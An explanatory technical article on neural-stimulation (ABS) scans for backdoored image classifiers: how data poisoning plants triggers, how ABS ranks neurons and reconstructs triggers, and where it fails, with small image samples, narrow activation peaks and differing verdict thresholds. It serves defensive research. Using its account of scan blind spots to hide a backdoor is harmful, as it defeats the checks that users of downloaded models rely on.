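# Weaknesses of neuron-stimulation scans for backdoored image classifiers

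## What is a backdoored image classifier, and how does neuron stimulation look for one?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "airplane". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier return a label an attacker chose in advance (the target label) when a picture contains a particular pattern (the trigger). On other pictures, the classifier works normally. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". People often run classifiers that strangers trained, either downloading them from a public collection or paying an outside firm to train them. Security researchers have therefore built tests that inspect a finished model for backdoors before anyone relies on it.

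A neuron-stimulation scan is a test of this kind that forces the model's inner neurons, one at a time, to different levels of activity and records which label's score goes up. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS). The name comes from electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which an experimenter passes a current through selected brain cells and watches for a reaction, such as pleasure or aversion. An artificial neuron is only a number in a computation, so stimulating it means overwriting that number and running the rest of the computation.

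### Classifiers, triggers and poisoned training data

These classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers that each contain many units called neurons. Each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies activations from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, and (in the usual design) replaces a negative total with zero. The first layer receives the picture's pixels. The last layer holds one output score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights, over many passes through a large set of labelled pictures, until the right label usually scores highest.

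A backdoor sits in those same weights, so there is no separate line of code that a reviewer could find and delete. The smallest network that Liu and colleagues scanned has about 470,000 weights, and the largest has about 145 million.

The attack dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described it in *BadNets*. They considered a customer who hires an outside firm to train a network because training takes weeks of computation on expensive hardware. They built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them, and otherwise performed as well as one without the backdoor. Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. When they reused the network for another task, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

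Data poisoning is the standard way to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, takes a random share of the training pictures, stamps the trigger on each of them, and changes their labels to the target label. Then the attacker trains the network on the mixture of altered and unaltered pictures in the ordinary way. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, illustrate this with photographs of stop signs that carry a yellow square and the label "speed limit sign"; an attacker could later fool a self-driving car with a sticky note. They write the stamping as a formula with two ingredients, a mask that marks which pixels the trigger covers and a pattern that supplies the new pixel values:

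stamped picture = (1 − mask) × original picture + mask × pattern

The mask is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The scan uses the same formula to build its own triggers.

For example, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier to distinguish 43 German traffic signs in 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Their trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the bottom right corner, chosen because nothing like it occurs naturally in the pictures. Across their tasks, they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training set, a share called the poisoning rate. The backdoored model labeled 96.51% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 96.83% for a model trained the same way on clean data. When they stamped the white square on the test pictures, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of images carrying the attacker's real trigger that receive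 the target label, was 97.40%.

Testing a suspect model on ordinary pictures does not help to find a backdoor. A difference of a third of a percentage point in accuracy is too small to raise suspicion, and most users have no clean version of the model to compare it with. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) call it infeasible to find the hidden behaviour by checking accuracy on held-out data without knowing the trigger. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, a paper on models that detect network intrusions, Høyheim, Eckhoff and Grov (2026) still describe detecting triggers as extremely difficult.

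Attackers can vary both the poisoning rate and the kind of trigger. The poisoning rate can be far lower than in the traffic-sign case. Li and colleagues report an attack on face recognition in which 50 poisoned pictures were enough to make a pair of glasses work as a trigger. Besides a patch, the trigger can be a faint change spread over the whole picture, or a photographic filter. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters, Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which turns it into a bluish black and white. A filter changes different pixels by different amounts in every picture, so a defender has no fixed pattern of pixels to find. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, and they call an attack whose trigger is a fixed pattern a pixel-space attack.

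Wang and colleagues describe two differences between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that a classifier nobody has tampered with gets them wrong. A backdoor's trigger works on arbitrary pictures, while an adversarial alteration fits one picture and usually fails on others. Someone also has to put a backdoor into the model, whereas an adversarial example requires no tampering.

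Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor by modifying a finished network. In 2018, Yingqi Liu, later the first author of the ABS paper, published an attack that does this without access to the original training data. The attacker selects a few inner neurons that respond strongly to changes in the input and designs a trigger that drives them to exceptionally large activations. A short round of retraining then ties those activations to the target label. By construction, particular neurons carry the hidden behaviour in such a model. ABS extends this idea to backdoors in general.

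### What the defender has, and what ABS assumes

In the setting Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker controls the whole training process and the model's code. The defender receives the finished model, including its weights, and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. The defender also has at least one benign image (correctly labelled and without a trigger) for each label, but has no training data and knows neither the trigger nor the target label.

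Liu and colleagues chose to use only one image per label because many models in public collections come with just a handful of sample pictures, sometimes a single test picture per label. Such arrangements remain common. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes a defender who receives a model from an untrusted third party and knows nothing about the trigger. It cites TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, as a testing framework that supplies benign example images with each model. The 2026 method works from a detector's raw predictions and doesn't need the weights, whereas ABS does because it has to change activations inside the network.

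ABS rests on two assumptions about the backdoor. Liu and colleagues first assume that each target label has a single trigger, which sends almost any picture to that label. *BadNets* described a sticker that turns stop signs into speed limits, but ABS looks for one that does this to every sign. An early outside review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), also notes that ABS could not handle several triggers aimed at the same label. The second assumption is that stimulating one neuron alone is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues call a neuron compromised if activation within some range drives the model to the target label on any image.

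The argument that a backdoor ends up in one neuron starts from the poisoned training set, which usually contains the same picture twice, once plain with its true label and once with the trigger and the target label. The two copies differ only in the trigger, which looks the same across all the poisoned pictures. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so it tends to turn the trigger into a strong feature of the target label. Liu and colleagues then make an empirical guess that one inner neuron, or a set of them, most likely represents such a feature. They call ABS a heuristic and say that the assumption held for the models and attacks they studied, but that more advanced attacks may break it.

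The assumption requires only that one neuron suffice, so others may suffice as well. Liu and colleagues found several compromised neurons in most of their backdoored models, with averages between 2 and 8 depending on the dataset and the network, and they report that a trigger built from any of them worked.

A second argument explains how so few images can be enough. A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. The region for an ordinary label is local, with pictures of airplanes near other pictures of airplanes. But the region for a backdoor's target label has to run across the whole space, because it must include any picture that carries the trigger. Liu and colleagues draw it as a sharp ridge that crosses the space from one side to the other. If the ridge does cross the whole space, a defender can start from any benign image, move in the direction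 of the compromised neuron's activation, and reach it. A handful of starting images should then work as well as thousands.

So the scan needs few images only if the trigger works on many kinds of images. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the ridge has gaps, and a scan that starts from a picture of another sign can miss the ridge.

### Step one: varying a neuron

The scan begins by running the model on a benign image and saving every activation. It then overwrites one neuron's activation with a series of values, keeping all the other neurons in the same layer at their saved values. For each new value, it runs the remaining layers and records the score of every label. Plotting a label's score against the neuron's activation gives a curve called the neuron stimulation function (NSF). Computing the curve exactly takes hours on a complex network, so ABS samples points along it instead.

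There is one NSF for each combination of image, neuron and label. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, so a defender with one image per category gets a hundred NSFs for every neuron.

Liu and colleagues explain the idea with a toy network that has two labels, airplane and car, and an inner layer with two neurons, α and β. The attacker's target label is car. On an ordinary picture, α has an activation of 20, β has an activation of 0, and the score for car is 0.1. A score close to 1.0 would mean that the network answers "car". Adding the trigger to the same picture raises α's activation to 70 and changes the answer to car.

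The defender knows nothing about the trigger and sees only the first of these two states, so the scan holds β at 0 and varies α. The score for car barely changes for most values of α but peaks sharply around 70. When the scan instead holds α at 20 and varies β, the score has no such peak. The defender therefore has reason to suspect α without having seen a picture that contains the trigger.

### Step two: ranking the neurons

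A real network has too many neurons for anyone to inspect the curves by eye, so ABS reduces each neuron to a single number. It first computes the elevation, which is how far the peak of an NSF lies above the label's score on the unaltered image. In the toy network, the score for car rises from 0.1 to 1.2, so the elevation is 1.1.

For a given neuron and label, the scan computes the elevation on every available image and keeps the smallest one. It skips the images that already belong to the label, since raising "car" on a picture of a car shows nothing. This leaves one value per label. The scan then sorts the values and subtracts the second highest from the highest:

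ranking score of a neuron = highest label's minimum elevation − second-highest label's minimum elevation

The neurons with the largest ranking scores become the candidate neurons. Both operations are meant to exclude neurons that respond to ordinary visual features. Taking the minimum over the images removes a neuron that has a large effect on one image and little effect on another, since a trigger should work on all of them. Subtracting the runner-up removes a neuron that raises several labels at once. Liu and colleagues give an example from a CIFAR-10 network where a benign neuron and a compromised neuron both raise label 0. The benign neuron also raises label 7 by a similar amount, which suggests that it represents a feature the two categories share.

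This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of the rule. Suppose a classifier has three labels (stop, yield and speed limit), and the defender has one picture of each sign. Each of the three neurons below raises the speed-limit label more than the other two labels.

| Neuron | Elevation of "speed limit" on the stop picture | Elevation of "speed limit" on the yield picture | Minimum | Minimum elevation of the next label | Ranking score |
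|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Neuron A ranks first by a wide margin because it raises only one label and does so on both pictures, even though neuron B has the highest single peak and neuron C the highest minimum. The ranking rule fits the assumed backdoor closely, but it would also rank a compromised neuron lower if it raised two labels or had a weak effect on just one of the available images.

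### Step three: building a trigger

A highly ranked neuron is not necessarily compromised, because the first step sets activations directly, to values that pictures may never produce. In a backdoored network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a benign neuron and a compromised neuron with similar NSFs, so both became candidates. They then ran all their pictures through the network, including the poisoned ones. The benign neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, where its curve shows no elevation. Its peak correctly showed how the later layers respond to higher activations, but none of the pictures produced them. A picture with the trigger drove the compromised neuron to 10.4.

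ABS therefore takes the top 10 candidates and tries to build, for each of them, a pattern that activates the neuron when somebody stamps it on a picture. This is the reconstructed trigger. The scan uses the stamping formula from above, starts with a random mask, and improves the mask and the pattern step by step by gradient descent. At each step it lowers a cost, which in words is:

cost = w₁ × (change in the other neurons of the layer) − w₂ × (activation of the candidate neuron) + w₃ × (size of the mask) − w₄ × (similarity of the stamped picture to the original)

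The w's are fixed weights that set how much each part counts. A low cost means that the pattern activates the candidate strongly, barely changes the other neurons in its layer, and covers little of the picture. If the mask grows past a set limit, a large penalty is added to the cost. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 6% of the picture in most of their experiments.

Keeping the rest of the layer still reproduces the conditions of the first step, in which the scan changed one neuron and froze the others. It also separates compromised neurons from benign ones. In a well-trained network, the same patch of pixels influences many benign neurons, so a pattern that raises one also raises others, and the intended label's score does not rise. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. They expect a compromised neuron to have much less of it, because the trigger has to work on any picture and therefore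 independently of whatever else the picture activates.

The stimulation step finds a range of activation where the label's score peaks, such as around 70 in the toy network, while the published cost function rewards the highest possible activation. These goals are equivalent when the score keeps rising with the activation, but when the peak is narrow, an optimiser could in principle push the activation past it.

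The stamping formula doesn't work for filter triggers because a filter has no mask, so ABS searches for a transformation of the whole picture. It stacks the picture with the maximum, minimum and average of each small neighbourhood of pixels, then looks for a single layer of multiplication that turns this stack into an altered picture that activates the candidate neuron. The similarity term in the objective matters mainly here, because it keeps the altered picture recognisable. A single layer is enough for the Nashville and Gotham filters, and Liu and colleagues left more complex transformations to later work.

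### Step four: testing the trigger on other images

The last step tests whether the reconstructed trigger works on images that weren't used to build it. ABS uses 30% of the benign images for the reconstruction and the rest for testing, so with ten images it builds the trigger from three and tests it on seven. It stamps the trigger on the test images and measures the percentage that the model then assigns to the suspected target label. Liu and colleagues call this percentage REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger.

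ASR measures how often the attacker's real trigger works, and REASR measures how often the pattern built by the scan works. The defender never sees the real trigger, and ABS bases its verdict on REASR alone. ASR is close to 100% for most working backdoors, but if REASR is low, the scan misses the backdoor.

In the toy network, the optimisation finds a pattern that raises α from 20 to 70, which raises the score for car from 0.1 to 1.2. When the defender stamps this pattern on the other benign images, the model classifies every one as "car". REASR is therefore 100%, and the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor with car as its target label. If the pattern had worked only on the building images, it would have been very weak evidence of a backdoor, because it is often possible to find a pattern that makes a model misclassify a few particular images.

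### Two rules for the verdict

The REASR of a real model is seldom exactly 100% or 0%, so someone has to decide how high it must be to count as proof. Two different rules are in use.

Under the rule in the 2019 paper, a model counts as backdoored if a candidate neuron's REASR is an outlier compared with the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model. The defender builds triggers for these neurons too, and their scores provide a baseline for what the procedure can achieve on that model with neurons that nobody suspects. Liu and colleagues do not specify how far from the baseline a score must be. They report raw REASR scores instead of verdicts because, they explain, the final classification depends on settings like this cutoff. Their evidence for ABS is a gap between the scores of a group of backdoored models and those of a group of benign ones. A user with a single downloaded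 model has no such groups to compare.

The other rule is a fixed threshold. Qiu and colleagues, who reran ABS from its released code, report that the code treats a model as backdoored when REASR exceeds 88%. Liu, who maintains the code, writes in the public instructions that the program prints the highest REASR it found for a model and saves the triggers that score above 80%, but gives no threshold for calling a model backdoored.

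The choice of rule can change the verdict on the same model. In the main detection experiment of the 2019 paper, the lowest REASR for a backdoored model was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was an image of a bomb. The matching benign model scored 5%. The backdoored model looks suspicious by comparison, but a fixed threshold of 88% would clear it. Clean models' scores also vary widely between networks. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the highest REASR among clean models ranged from about 9% for one network on traffic signs to about 58% for another on CIFAR-10, so a score of 60% would be extraordinary in the first setting but unremarkable in the second. Only a relative rule can account for this variation, but a fixed threshold ensures that two people who apply it to the same score reach the same verdict.

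The name ABS also covers more than one program. Liu's repository contains a Keras version, which works only on CIFAR-10 and comes with 20 benign and 21 backdoored models for testing, and a PyTorch version for the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition. The competition version changes the third step so that the optimisation directly raises the score of the suspected target label as well as activating the candidate neuron. This makes it a partly different method, because the original objective doesn't include the label's score and relies on the neuron's activation to raise it. The competition version might therefore find a backdoor that the original misses because no single neuron raises the label's score far enough. Any report of how well ABS performs should specify the version and the verdict rule.

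### Neural Cleanse, the main rival

Liu and colleagues compared ABS with Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2019 and which does not single out any neurons. Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest pattern that sends more than 99% of the clean images to that label. It relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Getting a classifier to label an arbitrary picture as a speed-limit sign normally takes extensive changes, but if a small white square is enough, the search will find a pattern about as small. Neural Cleanse then computes an anomaly index for each pattern by dividing the distance between its size and the median size by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.4826). If the index is above 2 for an unusually small pattern, the method reports a backdoor and names the label.

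Both methods end by reconstructing a trigger, but they treat its size differently. Neural Cleanse takes a small trigger as evidence of a backdoor, while ABS uses size only to limit its search and relies on whether the pattern works on images it was not built from. Liu and colleagues object that an attacker has little reason to keep a trigger small, since nobody sees it before the attack. They also object that going through the labels one by one is slow. In their test on a face-recognition model with 2,622 labels, Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours, while ABS took about five. Wang and colleagues had foreseen this problem and proposed a shortcut that ends the search early for most labels and runs it in full only for the most suspicious ones and a random sample of the others. On a model with 1,283 labels, it cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

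## How much does the result depend on the benign images used?

ABS is faster than Neural Cleanse and needs far fewer benign images. Liu and colleagues gave it one image per label in their main experiments and report detection rates above 90% in most cases. The total ranged from two images, for a model that sorts faces into male and female, to 2,622, for the face-recognition model. They claim only that one image per label was sufficient for the cases they studied.

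Neural Cleanse does much worse with only ten images. On CIFAR-10, with triggers that covered 6% of the image, it found about 67% of the backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images and about 20% when it had ten. With so few images, a small pattern can often send them all to an ordinary label too, so the target label no longer stands out. Liu and colleagues tried adding slightly altered copies of the ten images. Detection on one network rose from 40% to 60%, but the share of clean models that Neural Cleanse judged correctly fell from 85% to 40%. They suspect that the copies are too similar to the originals to add much variety.

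The comparison somewhat favors ABS. Its scores of 98% to 100% for pixel-space triggers on CIFAR-10 are averages of REASR over the backdoored models, whereas for Neural Cleanse, Liu and colleagues counted the models in which it identified the right target label. They also chose a trigger size that Neural Cleanse handles badly. In another of their CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered 4% of the image or less.

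ABS can work with ten pictures if the target label's region is a ridge that the scan reaches from any starting image. But the images also set the activations that stay fixed while one neuron varies, determine each neuron's rank through the minimum rule, and supply the sample on which ABS measures REASR. With seven pictures, that sample is small even if the ridge is perfect.

### The activations that stay fixed

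The activations that the starting image leaves in the rest of the layer affect a neuron's curve. Take the toy network again, with neurons α and β, and add a neuron γ in the next layer that receives input from both:

γ = max(0, w_α × α + w_β × β + b)

Here w_α and w_β are weights and b is a constant. If w_α is positive, γ stays at zero until α passes a certain point:

α = −(w_β × β + b) / w_α

Since β comes from the image, this point differs between images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w_α is 1, w_β is −2 and b is 0. Raising α to 70 brings γ to 70 on an image where β is 0, but only to 10 where β is 30, and it has no effect on γ where β is 40. If α can raise the score for "car" only through γ, the scan finds a high peak on the first image and a flat line on the third.

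An attacker who wants the trigger to work on every picture has a reason to train this dependence away. A high ASR is evidence that the training succeeded, but only for pictures that carry the trigger. The scan gives α the value the trigger would give it and leaves every other neuron at its value from a plain picture, whereas a real trigger usually changes some of the other neurons too. A backdoor can therefore work on almost every stamped picture and still have gaps in the ridge where the scan looks for it. Pictures from a different source than the training data, such as signs photographed with another camera, may also start the scan from neuron values that the training never covered.

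### Images generated from the model itself

Liu and colleagues ran one experiment that changed the starting images but kept the models the same, to test whether ABS could work for a defender who has no images. They generated one artificial image for each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels using model inversion, a technique that constructs an input the model assigns to a given label. Then they scanned 23 backdoored models of one design, a ten-layer network called NiN.

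Three of the 23 models had a REASR below 80%, whereas with real photographs the average REASR for this design was between 90% and 100% for every type of trigger. With its fixed threshold of 88%, the scan would therefore have missed at least those three backdoored models, plus any others that scored between 80% and 88%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to how the images were made. Model inversion maximises a label's score, so the artificial images score much higher for their own labels than photographs do. A reconstructed trigger has to overcome that score to change the classification, and in some cases the optimisation could not find a trigger that did, even when it started from a compromised neuron.

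The result mostly supports the ridge argument, because the scan still produced high scores for 20 models from images that look nothing like ordinary photographs. It also shows that the starting images can decide the outcome for a particular model. The explanation might extend to real photographs, so a set that the model classifies with unusual confidence could lower REASR in the same way. Liu and colleagues tried only one network design on one dataset, and they explicitly do not claim that ABS works without sample data in general.

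### How one weak image can hide a neuron

The ranking step scores each neuron by its lowest elevation on any image. Suppose the target label is "car" and the defender has one picture for each CIFAR-10 label. The scan skips the picture of a car and computes the elevation of "car" on the other nine. If a compromised neuron raises the "car" score by 12 on eight of them and by 1 on the ninth, the scan ranks it with an elevation of 1.

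The ranking score then subtracts the minimum elevation of the next label. An elevation cannot be negative, because the curve includes the score on the unaltered image, so the compromised neuron scores at most 1 for "car". A benign neuron that raises some label by 3 on every picture and the next label by 1 scores 2, so it ranks higher, although the compromised neuron's average elevation is almost 11. Ten benign neurons like this would fill the candidate list, and ABS would not try to build a trigger for the compromised one.

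Most of the backdoored models that Liu and colleagues scanned had several compromised neurons, which makes the result depend somewhat less on the images used. An image that works badly for one of these neurons may still work for the others, and only one of them has to be in the scan's top 10.

A wrong label could remove this protection, because the scan uses labels to decide which pictures to skip. If a picture of a car were labelled "truck", the scan would include it when computing the elevation of "car". That picture's "car" score is already high, so every neuron has less room to raise it. One mislabelled picture of the target category can therefore lower the "car" minimum of all the compromised neurons together.

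The damage depends on how far the backdoor pushes the score above its ordinary level. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, triggers built from compromised neurons raised the output score from about 10 to 113 on NiN, but only from about −0.4 to 9.2 on VGG, a larger network. A mislabelled car would probably matter little on NiN, but on VGG an ordinary car might raise the score much of the way to the backdoor's level.

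Adding images does not reliably solve the problem. When the defender adds a picture, the minimum elevation changes like this:

new minimum = the smaller of the old minimum and the elevation on the new picture

Adding an image can lower each minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The ranking score is the difference between two minima, so it can rise or fall. For example, a neuron with minima of 5 and 4 for its top two labels scores 1. If a new image has elevations of 5 and 1 for these labels, the second minimum falls to 1 and the score rises to 4.

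Each extra picture can help the minimum-elevation rule exclude benign neurons that have a large effect only on some pictures, but it may also be one on which the compromised neuron has little effect. Suppose a compromised neuron has little effect on 2% of all pictures. With nine pictures, the chance of including at least one of these is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. With five pictures per label, 45 pictures count, and the chance is about 60%. Adding pictures therefore changes the ranking but doesn't always improve it. Using the median elevation instead of the minimum would tolerate a few odd pictures, but it would also let through more of the benign neurons that the minimum excludes.

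### Measuring REASR on seven images

More images do help with the last step, the REASR test. With ten images, the 2019 paper's split leaves seven for this test. REASR can then take only eight values, and the highest below 100% is six out of seven, or 86%. This is under the 88% threshold that Qiu and colleagues found in the released code, so the trigger has to work on all seven images.

Suppose a reconstructed trigger would send 95% of all pictures to the target label. If the test images are independent draws, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the scan misses the backdoor about 30% of the time. With ten test images, one failure is allowed, and the chance of a miss falls to about 9%.

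The table extends the calculation to other numbers of test images. The traffic-sign classifier's 43 images would leave 30 for the test, and a CIFAR-10 set of 50 would leave 35. The last column gives the chance of the opposite error, in which a pattern from a clean model passes the threshold by luck. It assumes a pattern that would work on 80% of all images, as a strong ordinary feature sometimes can.

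| Test images | Successes needed to exceed 88% | Chance that a 95% trigger falls short | Chance that an 80% pattern passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 21% |
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 38% |
| 30 | 27 | 6% | 12% |
| 35 | 31 | 3% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 881 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last column does not fall steadily because the threshold rounds differently for each number of images. Ten images allow one failure and seven allow none, so the useless pattern passes more often with ten.

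These figures are for a single trigger. ABS builds one for each of its ten candidates and uses the highest REASR, so it has several chances to detect a model with several compromised neurons. This lowers the risk of a miss, but by less than independent attempts would, because all the attempts use the same test images and an image that resists one trigger will often resist the others.

Assuming that every image has the same chance of success can also make the scan look more reliable than it is. With one image per label, each test picture shows a different kind of object. Suppose the trigger always works on six of the seven kinds and works 65% of the time on the seventh. The average success rate is still 95%, but the scan misses the backdoor 35% of the time. Source-specific backdoors, which work only on pictures with certain labels, are an extreme case, and Liu and colleagues needed five additional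 images per label to look for them.

The published scores suggest that ABS did not hold back 70% of the images for testing. Two individual backdoored CIFAR-10 models have a REASR of 90%, which is possible with ten test images but not with seven. Individual traffic-sign models have scores of 95% and 98%, which match 41 and 42 successes out of 43. With 30 test images, the nearest possible scores would be 93% and 97%. The scores are consistent with a test on every image the defender supplied, including those from which ABS built the trigger. In the instructions for the released CIFAR-10 program, Liu writes that it reads a file of ten images and analyzes them, and does not mention a split. The repository also contains a file of 50 images, with the advice that using more "can increase stability".

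Testing on all ten images, including the three used to build the trigger, misses fewer real triggers but passes more false ones. If the trigger always works on those three, a trigger with 95% success on new pictures misses the threshold only about 4% of the time. But the 80% pattern from a clean model passes about 58% of the time, compared with 21% on seven fresh images. A perfect score on ten images is also weak evidence of a perfect trigger. Even if all ten were new, a pattern that works on only 74% of pictures would succeed on all of them one time in twenty.

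A defender who can find more pictures can avoid most of this dependence by scanning with a few images and testing on many. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 models from a public collection using one image per label, then tested the resulting patterns on 1,000 randomly selected pictures. One pattern made an age classifier assign 88.1% of the faces to the 25–32 group. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error is about one percentage point, so another draw could easily have put this model below an 88% threshold. The model still stood out, because the next highest score among the 15 age classifiers was 57%.

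The number of test images also matters when comparing the 2019 results with later ones. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues reported scores such as 0.5767 and 0.2124 for CIFAR-10 models. Ten images cannot produce such fractions, so they must have used a much larger test set. The low scores are therefore probably not due to chance in a small sample.

### Scans with little or no clean data

No published study appears to have run ABS on the same models with different samples of benign images, images from another source, or wrong labels. Qiu and colleagues varied the network, the dataset and the poisoning rate, but not the images. The algorithm makes the result sensitive to individual images, but apart from the experiment with artificial images, nobody seems to have measured how sensitive it is.

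Researchers have tried to reduce the need for clean data in other ways. In 2020, *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* proposed two detectors, one for defenders with limited data and one for defenders with none. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considered a developer who can run a model but cannot look inside it, and who has only a small set of clean images, which the attacker supplies with the model.

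Where the images come from matters for ABS too. An attacker who publishes the model and supplies the images with it chooses the scan's starting points. The user can collect other images instead, but they may differ from the training data in ways that also affect the scan.

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger instead of stimulating neurons, so it has no fixed activations and no minimum rule. It starts with a random trigger of a given type, such as a patch or a filter, and changes it a little at a time. It keeps changes that make the trigger work better and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck. It compares triggers using a continuous version of ASR, because a small improvement may not change any picture's label and would then leave the ordinary percentage the same. Popovic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9998 between the two measures.

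A continuous score gets more information out of each picture than a count of successes. But DeBackdoor has to estimate a success rate from a small batch, so it still has the sampling problem. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that DeBackdoor needs less than 1% of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that could mean almost 500 pictures, nearly fifty times as many as ABS had.

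*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes a method called TRIM that needs no clean pictures. TRIM looks for suspicious regions in each picture the deployed model receives, reconstructs some of them, and checks whether the model's answer changes. This can protect a running system, but it does not show whether a newly downloaded model contains a backdoor.

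## What can the scan's sampling and search limits miss?

Even with perfect benign images, the scan can miss a backdoor if it never tests the activation at which a compromised neuron raises the target label. ABS samples each neuron stimulation function (NSF) at a limited number of activation values and assumes that nothing important happens between them. It then builds triggers for only ten neurons and limits how much of the picture each trigger may cover. Any of these limits can let a backdoor go undetected, even if it depends on a single neuron.

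### Why the curve consists of straight pieces

The NSF has a simple shape in networks that use ReLU, the usual rule that replaces a neuron's negative total with zero. Suppose that neuron α in the toy network feeds two neurons in the next layer, γ and θ. The scan holds β at 0, so only α varies. With invented weights, the two neurons are:

γ = max(0, α − 69)

θ = max(0, α − 70)

Each stays at zero up to a certain value of α and then rises in a straight line. Liu and colleagues call the value where the line changes direction a turn point. It is 69 for γ and 70 for θ. A neuron κ one layer further on receives both:

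κ = max(0, γ − 2 × θ)

Between neighbouring turn points, γ and θ are both straight lines, so their weighted sum is too. The sum inside κ can therefore bend only at 69 and 70. Replacing negative values with zero adds a turn point at 71, where the sum crosses zero. So κ is 0 up to 69, rises to 1 at 70, falls back to 0 at 71 because θ counts double, and stays at 0. If the score for "car" is 0.1 + 1.1 × κ, it peaks at 1.2 when α is 70 and is 0.1 when α is outside the range from 69 to 71.

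The same argument applies to every further layer. The pieces always join because neither adding lines nor cutting them off at zero creates a jump. Liu and colleagues extend the result to convolutional and pooling layers, which they convert into ordinary layers, and to the layers in residual networks that add two signals. A straight piece between two turn points is highest at one of its ends, so a scan that sampled every turn point could not miss a peak, however narrow.

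The difficulty is the number of turn points. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after α can produce N turn points, one for each neuron. These divide the line into N + 1 ranges, and each neuron in the next layer can add a turn point inside every range, for about N² in total. After k layers, the worst case is on the order of Nᵏ, which is a billion for three layers of 1,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues say real networks have far fewer, but their exact program still took hours on a complex model such as ResNet. They considered this too slow for a practical scanner, so they used sampling instead.

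### How ABS chooses its sample points

ABS starts at the neuron's activation on the benign image and samples in both directions. Going down, it stops at 0, because a ReLU activation can't be negative. Activations have no upper limit, so ABS relies on all the curves being straight beyond the last turn point to decide when to stop going up. Once every label's slope has stayed the same for several samples, it lengthens its steps exponentially to confirm that the slopes stay constant, then stops.

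ABS checks three neighbouring points at a time. If the points on any label's curve are not on one line, there must be a turn point among them, so ABS takes extra samples in between. To save time, it treats three points that are almost on a line as if they were exactly on it.

Three sampled points can fall on a straight line even when there is a narrow peak between two of them. ABS therefore uses different sample points for different labels. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the samples on one curve miss a sharp peak, but those on a second curve, taken at slightly different activations, show a bend. ABS then samples that area more densely and finds the peak on the first curve.

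### When a narrow peak escapes

Suppose ABS samples the score for "car" in the example above every 10 units. If it starts at 20, it samples the top of the peak at 70. If it starts at 23 on another image, it samples 63 and 73, gets 0.1 both times, and misses the peak. With a random starting point, the chance of sampling inside a peak 2 units wide is 2 in 10.

Suppose that the curve for "airplane" also bends between 69 and 71, and that its sample points lie 5 units away from those for "car". The chance that at least one sample lands in that range is 40%. With ten labels whose curves all bend there and whose sample points are evenly offset by 1 unit, at least one sample always lands in the range. A classifier that only sorts faces into male and female has two curves, so the chance is at most 40%.

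This protection requires other labels' curves to bend in the same place, which they probably do, because a neuron such as κ usually feeds into every output label. Liu and colleagues also observe that a compromised neuron often lowers the other labels' scores while raising the target label's. But the bend must exceed the tolerance for nearly straight lines. If ABS ignored deviations smaller than a quarter of the peak's height, the outer quarter unit on each side would not count, and a single curve's chance would fall from 20% to 15%. A label whose score changes only slightly might not help at all. The extra samples must also come close to the top, since ABS uses the highest sampled score as the peak.

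The offsets may be unnecessary, because one run of the remaining layers produces the scores of all labels. Ten labels with sample points 1 unit apart require a run at every unit, and those runs also produce the score for "car" at every unit. A program that kept all these scores would find the peak directly, even if no other curve bends.

The minimum-elevation rule makes a missed peak more serious. If the samples miss the peak on just one image, the elevation on that image is close to zero, and so is the neuron's minimum. With one CIFAR-10 picture per label, nine images count toward the minimum. If the chance of finding the peak is 98% on each image, the chance of finding it on all nine is 83%. At 40% per image, it is about one in 3,800. These figures assume that hits and misses are independent across images, which is plausible if the starting activations differ. A program that used the same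 activation values for every image would tend to find or miss the peak on all of them together.

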